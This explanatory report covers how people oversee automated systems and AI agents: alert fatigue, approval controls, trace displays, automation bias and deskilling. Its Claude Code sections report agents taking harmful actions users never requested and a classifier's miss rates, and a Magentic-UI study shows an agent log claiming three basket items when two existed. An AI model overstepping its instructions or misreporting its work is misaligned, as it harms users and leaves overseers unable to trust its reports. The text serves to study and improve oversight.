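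More selective alerts can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined warnings that appeared when a patient's genes affected how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. It was 60% for patients who had been prescribed such a painkiller before and about 4% for those who had not. Clinicians may have reasoned that patients with a previous prescription already tolerated the drug. That reasoning could be wrong if the drug's harm builds up over time, so hiding the alert for these patients would be risky. It would be better to show the previous prescription in the alert and explain whether it changes the risk.

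For process plants, the American standard ISA-18.2 treats about one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and about two as the most they can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. At one every ten minutes, a twelve-hour night shift has room for 72 alarms. If the plant's existing alarms already take up 60 of these, the pump model can add 12. During the grid disturbance that sets off forty alarms, the model should hold back any that can wait. These rates are guidelines for conventional alarms, and an operator may need longer to assess a model's diagnosis.

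### When nobody answers

An operator who is dealing with another alarm may not see a request at all, so the designer has to decide what happens when it goes unanswered. Software tools for approvals usually offer a time limit. Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives an example in which a system sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. In another, the request expires after seven days, and the developer can then pass it on or reject it automatically.

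Automatic rejection is sensible for an expense claim but not for every request. If nobody answers the warning about pump 3, the pump may fail if the system rejects the warning, and the plant may lose cooling if the system shuts the pump down. A better default is to start the standby pump and leave pump 3 running, which has little downside and lets the operator choose either course later. *AI-in-the-Loop* (Schöning and Westerkamp, 2023) describes two other safeguards for automatic controllers: a conventional controller can take over when values cross a limit, or the AI can make only small adjustments to the conventional controller's settings. Either keeps the process within safe bounds while the system waits for a person.

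Approvals, like requests, need a time limit. Suppose the operator approves a changeover at 22:00, but another job delays it until 23:30. By then the load may have risen, or the standby pump may have developed a leak. The system should check the conditions again and ask for a new approval if they have changed. An approval could also lapse as soon as the load moves outside the range the operator saw.

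If the system passes a request to somebody else, that person needs time to understand the situation. In a 2014 driving-simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over from an automated system. A supervisor called to an unfamiliar alarm may need several minutes. Suppose pump 3 needs a changeover within ten minutes and the changeover takes two. If the supervisor needs four minutes to understand the problem and one to decide, the system has to call them by minute three. If it sends a reminder at minute five and doesn't call the supervisor until minute eight, the supervisor will have no time to help.

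The request should come with its history, including what the first operator saw and did. The interface should also show who is now responsible for the decision, so that two people don't give conflicting commands. If the first operator returns, the screen can show that the supervisor has taken over and include an option to hand the case back.

The log must record an unanswered request as unanswered, not as an approval. If a quarter of requests expire, a quarter of the decisions are made by default. The plant then has to reduce the number of requests, add staff, or accept that it has automated those cases and test the default action accordingly.

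## Supervising agents that work in many steps

An operator can weigh all the evidence for a single pump warning at once, but an agent presents a plan and then carries out dozens of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Suppose the operator accepts the warning about pump 3 and an agent arranges the repair. It looks up the pump's history, identifies the bearing, checks the stock, orders the part, books a crew and updates the maintenance schedule. Even though the plan is sound, the agent may enter "pump 13" on the order form and buy the wrong bearing.

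Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes 40 actions without a mistake only 67% of the time. In most of the other cases, the operator has to find one bad action among 39 good ones.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a small icon, a checkbox or one argument in a command, such as the pump number, can have disproportionate consequences. A mistake that would only be text in a conversation can delete a file or transfer money when an agent makes it. The type of action is a poor guide to the danger, since a single click can confirm a deletion. The screen may also change between when the agent reads it and when it acts.

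The operator follows the work through a trace, the record of the agent's plan, reasoning and actions. To act on what it shows, they need controls for each stage of the task. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that has most of these controls. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes a plan and delegates the steps to other agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. It can also delegate steps to the user. In one example, an employee booking a shuttle to work corrects the booking link in the plan, interrupts the agent to pick another seat, enters the payment details and approves the booking.

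Each control can reveal some errors in the pump repair and not others:

| Control | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | No step for checking the stock | A wrong pump number that the agent enters later |
| Approving an action | An order for pump 13, if the request names the pump | A step that the agent skipped |
| Watching | The agent opening the wrong pump's page | Anything that happens while the operator looks away |
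| Pausing | Nothing new, but it gives the operator time to read | Effects of actions already taken |
| Taking over | An obstacle, such as a form that rejects the order | Mistakes in the steps the agent has finished |
| Checking the result | A delivery date later than the repair date | An assumption that the summary leaves out |
| Undoing | Nothing new; the operator must already have found the error | Effects outside the software, such as a crew already on its way |

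### Editing the plan

Before Magentic-UI acts, its Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear, then lists the planned steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a chat box, and work starts only when they accept the plan. Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language because the user and the agent can work from the same text. A plan written as a program would be more flexible, but fewer people could read it.

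Editing the agent's plan lets users add knowledge that the agent lacks. For example, if the agent plans to search Amazon for a laptop charger, a user who knows that only Microsoft's website officially sells it can change that step. The correction takes seconds, whereas an agent that starts in the wrong place may work for hours before anyone notices.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside a document that a scientific researcher shares with an agent. Either can carry out each step, and the document shows their roles and progress. According to Mozannar and colleagues, Cocoa's agent can't hand a step to the user during the work or revise the plan after the planning phase, whereas Magentic-UI can do both. Cocoa suits a researcher who knows in advance which steps need their judgement, but Magentic-UI is more useful when a step fails unexpectedly, for example because a supplier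 has run out of bearings.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) adds a review screen to agents that normally run in a text terminal. In the paper's example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, planned the training of an image classifier. In the terminal, it asked the user to choose a software framework without showing the steps that would follow. AgentClick showed the whole plan as a row of cards, and the user added an instruction to save the model every ten rounds of training. Zhuang and colleagues demonstrated the system with walkthroughs like this one but ran no controlled study, so it isn't known whether the cards help people find more errors.

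People who help to plan may also trust the result too much. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied people who used agents as daily assistants. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), that study found that involving users in planning didn't help them trust the agent appropriately, which means relying on it when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. A likely reason is that people can tell little from a good plan about how well the agent will carry it out. For example, an operator who approved the steps for pump 3 has no reason to expect the agent to send an order for pump 13.

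### Approving actions

Magentic-UI asks for approval before an action that the user couldn't reverse. The request helps only if it includes the detail that could be wrong. An operator who reads to the end can catch the mistake in "Order one bearing for pump 13, delivery Thursday", but not in "Order the bearing?" Four participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting. AgentClick lets users do this by rewriting a single paragraph of an email, or by approving some parts of a change to a program and sending others back with notes.

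The more often an agent asks, the less attention each request is likely to get. Anthropic has published usage data on this approval fatigue and used it to justify changes to its own product. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. It also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests.

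As with hospital alerts, a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are safe. Neither does the difference between plans and requests, since a plan offers more to disagree with. The same post describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a general coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

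The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The drop over the session is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

Many users skip some or all approval requests. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. These figures cover one product, used mostly by programmers, but they suggest that people may stop using a control they find tiresome, even if the product's description still includes it.

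### Replies to approval fatigue

One way to reduce the number of approval requests is to limit what the agent can do. A developer can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't reach anything valuable, or write narrow rules for what it may do without approval. The plant could let the agent spend up to €500 with approved suppliers and block it from the pump controls. The operator then no longer reviews actions within those limits, so the agent can still buy the wrong bearing for €240. The limits also rule out some useful work. As Anthropic notes, each new capability needs configuring, and a task that requires network access breaks the isolation.

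Limits can also target irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public API appeared irreversible. Asking an operator only about these would produce about 8 requests per 1,000 actions. However, Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic often couldn't see the larger system around them. The software would also need to recognise irreversible actions before they happened.

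In grouped review, the operator makes one decision about several actions. The pump agent could prepare the order, the crew booking and the schedule change, then show all three under the heading "Repair of pump 13". An operator who knows the repair is for pump 3 needs to notice the mistake only once. But the agent must either hold back the actions until they are all ready, which delays the order, or request approval before it has settled the details. A careless click also approves the whole group.

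The third reply is to have software check each action first. Claude Code's auto mode allows actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project, and sends riskier ones to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It works in two stages:

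1. A fast filter flags anything suspicious. On its own, it would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of the actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.
2. A slower check reconsiders the flagged actions. This cuts the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raises the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user for input.

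The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

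In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. People could still be useful as a second check, because someone who saw three requests a day instead of fifty an hour might read them properly. The post doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused in this experiment, so it doesn't show the full drawbacks of either.

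Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

An automatic check cannot use information that only the operator has. For example, a classifier would find nothing wrong with an order for a new bearing for pump 3, even if the operator had just heard that the pump will be scrapped. The designer can still have the system ask the operator to approve such purchases, using the cost rule to decide when to ask, and leave routine actions to the software.

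### Watching, pausing and taking over

Users who stop approving each action can still step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

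Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving actions to monitoring them. That interpretation is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something. Claude classified 32% of the interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as occurring because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A slow agent is easy to notice, unlike a wrong argument in an action that appears to succeed.

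Magentic-UI makes watching easier by showing the agent's browser live, animating its clicks and marking progress through the plan. When the agent finishes a step, the interface collapses that step's actions under a heading. But eight of the 12 participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do other work while the agent ran. Only two learned that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affected a price. Magentic-UI asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be looking at the right moment.

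Software can monitor an agent continuously, and may find problems that no check before the action could have caught. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,000 randomised trials with simulated robots. Several methods were equally good at filtering actions in advance, but only the system that also monitored the robots detected conditions that changed during an action, and it detected 61.3% of them. Unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of these cases with the system and 100% without it. A simulated robot provides precise data on its position and forces, so monitoring an agent that moves between websites could be harder.

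When the operator pauses an agent, an action may be half finished. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the system could abort immediately or finish the current step. If the pump agent has submitted the order but hasn't recorded it, an immediate stop could lead the next shift to order a second bearing. Finishing the step would prevent that, but the operator may have paused because the step was wrong. The screen should therefore show which step is under way and what remains incomplete before the operator chooses.

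In Magentic-UI, a user takes over by clicking in the agent's browser. The system hands over control immediately and reminds the user to tell the agent about any changes they make. A user who changes a delivery address and forgets to mention it may leave the agent working from the old one. It would be safer for the agent to reread the page and list the differences before it continues.

The agent can also hand work to the user. The Orchestrator decides when to do so from a written description of the user's role, which instructs it to ask the user for clarification, or for help after the other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording by informal trial because they had no data on when best to interrupt. Their rule spares the user some interruptions, but it can't help when an agent fails without detecting the failure.

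### Checking the result

Magentic-UI ends each task with a final answer, and the user can then ask follow-up questions or go back through the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, to find out whether this is enough to catch errors. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, they ran three tasks at once with all of Magentic-UI's controls available. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the results were as follows:

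| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online basket | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Over half of the 31 attempts therefore ended in a wrong result. The study doesn't show what share of errors people caught, because its count leaves out the ones they corrected along the way. In one error that went uncorrected, a participant in the pizza task added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log recorded three added items, and the participant believed it, although the basket held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the trace contained no wrong action, but the agent hadn't scrolled down to the relevant section.

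In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

People also changed their minds about what counted as correct. When one person noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes, they thought five was probably enough. Others added menu items once they saw what the restaurant offered. An agent can't get all such preferences from the original request, so people would still need to review its work even if it made no mistakes.

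### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays for the second study. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A citation display gave a short written answer with links from its claims to screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests to the museum.

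Each participant judged three finished tasks with each display. Two of the three answers were wrong. Participants could also say they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Right judgements of wrong answers | Right judgements of correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
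| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. Each display had its own tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The recorded times include thinking aloud. These results are enough to choose a design for further testing, but they don't establish that one display is better than another.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. At the plant, a flowchart of "identify bearing, check stock, order part" would look equally reasonable for pump 3 and pump 13. A specification display would list the requirement "the bearing fits pump 3", which the operator could check against the order. But participants found this display disconnected from what the agent had done. They turned to the full trace eight times when using it, four times with the flowchart and twice with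 the citation display.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification display with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the supporting text and screenshot. Icons showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or found too little information. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with one modelled on the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

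The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of the results:

*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>old</sub>) / *s*.

*M* is an average, *s* is the standard deviation and *J* is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. When people recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 seconds and applying the correction gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

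| Measure | Old display | New display | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | Includes zero |
| Accuracy over all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display, up from 35. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. The new display saved time but did not help people find more mistakes, and it made them more confident in the ones they missed.

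The study had too few people to estimate any of these effects precisely. The confidence interval for accuracy, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so a larger study could still find that the display helps or harms. The interval for time includes zero, so the display may not speed people up. The interval for people's confidence barely excludes zero, and this effect was the largest of several compared, so chance is more likely to have exaggerated it. Several judgements also came from the same person, so they provide less information than the same number from different people.

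Participants could use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may also have evened out their accuracy with the two displays and hidden a benefit. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. The researchers wrote the requirements and highlights by hand, whereas a real product would have to generate them and would make mistakes.

The green check marks are a plausible cause of the extra confidence. The researchers marked requirements according to the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a check mark. In the pump example, a green mark beside "the bearing fits pump 3" would discourage the operator from looking at the order. The screen could instead show the pump numbers from the operator's request and the supplier's order side by side for the operator to compare. Because these are numbers, ordinary software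 could also compare them and flag the mismatch without relying on the agent's account.

### Undoing

An operator who finds the wrong pump number wants to correct that step and keep the rest of the work. Four participants in the first study asked for a way to return to the step with the error, change it and continue from there. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues leave this to future work. Correcting an earlier step is harder than undoing a single edit, because later steps may depend on it. If the agent booked the crew for Thursday because the wrong bearing would arrive on Wednesday, correcting the order should also reopen the booking. The system therefore has to record which earlier results each step used.

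An undo button cannot take back an email that a supplier has already read. A new action, such as cancelling the order, may compensate, but it can cost money or fail. Even in simulated robot trials, where the researchers controlled every condition, the recovery procedure that Qin and colleagues tested succeeded only 90.7% of the time.

Operators are safer if the system prepares a way to undo an action before taking it. For example, Claude Code automatically checks for unsaved changes before running a command that could discard them. The pump agent could reserve the bearing for an hour before buying it, so that cancelling costs nothing. The request for approval could also state how long the operator has to change their mind.

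### Regulating the interface

Developers can remove such controls when they find them inconvenient, or when tests show that users prefer a simpler screen. For this reason, the paper by Feng, Kim and colleagues proposes regulating the interfaces of agents, much as some laws already require a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six design patterns that a regulator could require:

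- Visible thoughts, plans and actions let users trace what the agent is doing. The stated reasons may not match the model's actual computation, and too much detail overwhelms people.
- Control transfer lets users interrupt the agent or take over. The design must deal with actions already in progress.
- Watch mode requires the user's direct supervision on sensitive pages, such as a bank's website, and limits what the agent records there. A person who has to watch may still stop paying attention.
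- Custom rules let users decide when the agent must ask for approval. The agent has to interpret vague rules correctly, and the system has to reject rules that disable its safeguards.
- Editable memory lets users inspect and correct what the agent has stored about them. Developers could defeat the purpose by hiding it deep in a menu.
- Sandbox displays show that the agent is working in isolation and whether the isolation is intact. A poor measure could make a broken sandbox look safe.

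AgentClick shows why users should be able to choose whether an edit applies only to the current case or also to later ones, as with a correction to a pump sensor. When a user edits a draft and gives a reason, the system stores the reason for future sessions. In one walkthrough, the user asked for emoji and a lighter style in one reply, and the agent wrote the next reply the same way. That saves effort if the user wants all their emails to sound like that, but it could be embarrassing if the next one goes to a customer with a complaint.

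Feng, Kim and colleagues recommend that regulators start with the patterns that developers have the least reason to adopt. Many products already display the agent's reasoning because users like it, but few report whether the sandbox is intact. The paper also suggests that government institutes and independent evaluators check whether each pattern works as expected, and that researchers test its effects on users.

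Those tests matter most for the trace, because a developer could comply with a rule that requires a trace by providing one that people can't use to find errors. Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had the complete trace, free use of the web and about five minutes per answer, and they still missed almost half of the wrong answers. A useful rule would have to state what share of an agent's errors people must be able to find with the trace, and how quickly.

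## Keeping operators from approving without judging

Operators may approve outputs without judging them even when they have a clear display, working controls and a manageable number of requests. This has five likely causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, asking operators to record their own diagnosis first won't help if they have thirty seconds to decide, nor will giving more time to operators whose manager blames them whenever they stop a pump.

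| Cause | At pump 3 | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the model's answer first | The screen shows "worn bearing", and the operator looks only for signs of wear | Have the operator decide first, or delay the answer |
| Time pressure | The operator has one minute for a check that takes five | Send fewer cases, warn earlier or make the automatic response safe |
| Rare errors | The last 200 warnings were right | Use alarms and automatic checks, and rotate the people who watch |
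| No authority to disagree | Operators must justify a rejection in writing, but not an approval | Protect well-founded rejections and separate conflicting roles |
| Loss of skill | The operator hasn't diagnosed a pump alone for two years | Schedule practice without the model |

A plant can tell some of these causes apart by having operators diagnose an old case with plenty of time and without the model's answer. If they diagnose it correctly but accept the model's wrong answer to a similar case during a shift, they haven't lost the skill.

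### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

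| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did best but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. Because the system was simulated, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, advises against applying the figures directly to practice.

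AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers assessed mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The test set contained 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Readers typically found 71% of these alone and 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the tool (0.44 times per second against 0.47) and for slightly less time. Those changes are small compared with the drop in cancers found, so inattention probably isn't the whole explanation.

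When the tool wrongly marked healthy tissue, readers cleared 39% of these cases, compared with 21% when they worked alone. One possible reason is that a mark, unlike a missing mark, gives the reader something to check. But wrong marks misled readers in other studies, including the radiologists who read chest X-rays for Bernstein and colleagues. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. False findings by the AI cut inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings from 19 out of 30 to 7. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both with and without the AI.

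Experience protected readers completely against wrong AI suggestions in one of these studies but only partly in another, so a plant can't assume that its senior operators will catch the model's mistakes. None of the three studies varied when the suggestion appeared, so their results don't separate the effect of seeing it first from general trust in the AI.

### Making people think before they see the answer

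Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick judgements and push people to think a decision through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs did one of the following:

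- asked participants to decide first, then showed the suggestion and let them change their answer;
- made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion;
- showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The results for identifying the ingredient were as follows:

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
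| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could have been due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

Forcing didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. The published averages imply that it raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but lowered it by about 5 points, from 72% to 67%, when the AI was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, forcing helps on balance only when the model is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is fifty times as harmful as rejecting a right one, that threshold falls to about 0.5%. These thresholds are rough, because they depend on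 a small difference between rounded averages, and they leave out the operator's time. But they suggest reserving forcing for decisions where a missed error would do serious harm.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but these differences were not significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. As with the RoboLeader displays, user ratings are a poor guide to which design helps people catch more errors.

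Buçinca and colleagues also compared the benefits for people with high and low "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups identify the ingredient. It raised accuracy on the complete answer from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, but only the first increase was significant. Operators who dislike this kind of effort may therefore need a simpler check or more training. The session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether forcing still works on tired operators who have used it for a month.

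### When forcing is worth the delay

Deciding first takes the most effort, because the operator has to complete a diagnosis for every case. It makes sense when the operator can reach an answer from the evidence in the time available and a wrong approval would be expensive, as with a decision to scrap pump 3. It also produces a record of operators' unaided answers, which a plant needs to train a system that learns when to defer. With dozens of routine warnings a night, it would use up time that the operator needs for the serious ones.

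Delaying the display takes less of the operator's time. With 20 warnings in a shift, a 30-second delay adds ten minutes. The delay is worthwhile if the operator has evidence to study while waiting, so the screen could show the sensor curves immediately and the diagnosis half a minute later. With a blank screen, a busy operator will probably turn to another task. In the experiment, the delay was disguised by a message that the AI was processing the image. A plant should tell its operators that the delay is deliberate, because they may lose trust in the system if they discover a pretence. Showing the answer only on request adds just a click, so it suits less serious decisions, but an operator in a hurry can click straight away.

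The interface can also prompt operators to say what assumption their approval rests on, or what evidence would change their minds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest these questions but don't test them. A specific question is easier to answer well. If the maintenance record shows work on pump 3 today, the screen could show the question "Did the vibration change before or after the sensor was replaced?" Answering might take ten seconds and could expose the loose sensor. Operators would soon answer automatically if the same question appeared with every warning, so it should appear only when the record gives a reason to doubt the assumption.

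None of these measures suits an operator who is already short of time. That operator needs fewer cases or an earlier warning. The AI's output can also add to the operator's workload. In the study by Yan Chen's team, readers typically spent 25 seconds on a case with no AI marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

### Bainbridge's argument

Rare errors and loss of skill are the main subjects of Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial process control. Her argument runs as follows:

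1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator's job becomes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of watching, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.
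3. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to form. Operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.
4. The need to take over usually arises when something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual just when they may have less.
5. Watching doesn't keep people ready. Even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm has to do this job, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails.
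6. The operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because the plant installed the computer to weigh more factors and decide faster than a person could. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, although the plant may have automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough.

Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most operator training. She also warned that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual control, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

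The argument combines findings on vigilance and manual skill with inferences about control rooms. The half-hour limit comes from studies of continuous watching, so it doesn't apply directly to someone who reviews separate cases. But reviewing separate cases creates a similar problem when errors are rare. If the pump model issues 20 warnings a month and 1% are wrong, an operator will see a wrong one about every five months. An operator who approves every warning will be right 99% of the time and will get little feedback that anything is wrong.

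Bainbridge rejected some obvious remedies. Making operators write a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Deliberately making the computer fail more often would destroy trust in it. Planted errors carry the same risk if they disrupt real work.

Rotation is a better remedy for tired attention, but how much it disrupts the work depends on the job. Two people who review separate images can swap every half hour with almost no disruption. In a control room where operators need 15 to 30 minutes to understand the state of the process, swapping that often would leave them uninformed for much of each turn. The plant should instead use alarms to monitor the process and rotate operators less often, with overlapping turns for the handover. Rotation won't help an operator who lacks the skill or authority to reject a wrong output.

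### Does using AI reduce skill?

The best-known evidence that AI can have this effect comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths. Once the AI was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether it was used. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after.

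The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop that remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Since the researchers didn't assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They acknowledge that this may have affected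 the results, and that unusually high starting rates at two centres may have fallen back towards the average by chance.

Another figure from the study supports this caution. With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before its introduction, although this drop wasn't significant after adjustment. Loss of skill, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain a lower rate even with the AI's help.

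Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably finds growths. If doctors have lost the skill, they need practice, but if they have come to expect the tool's marks, a clear reminder that the AI is off may be enough. In their reply, three of the original researchers call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

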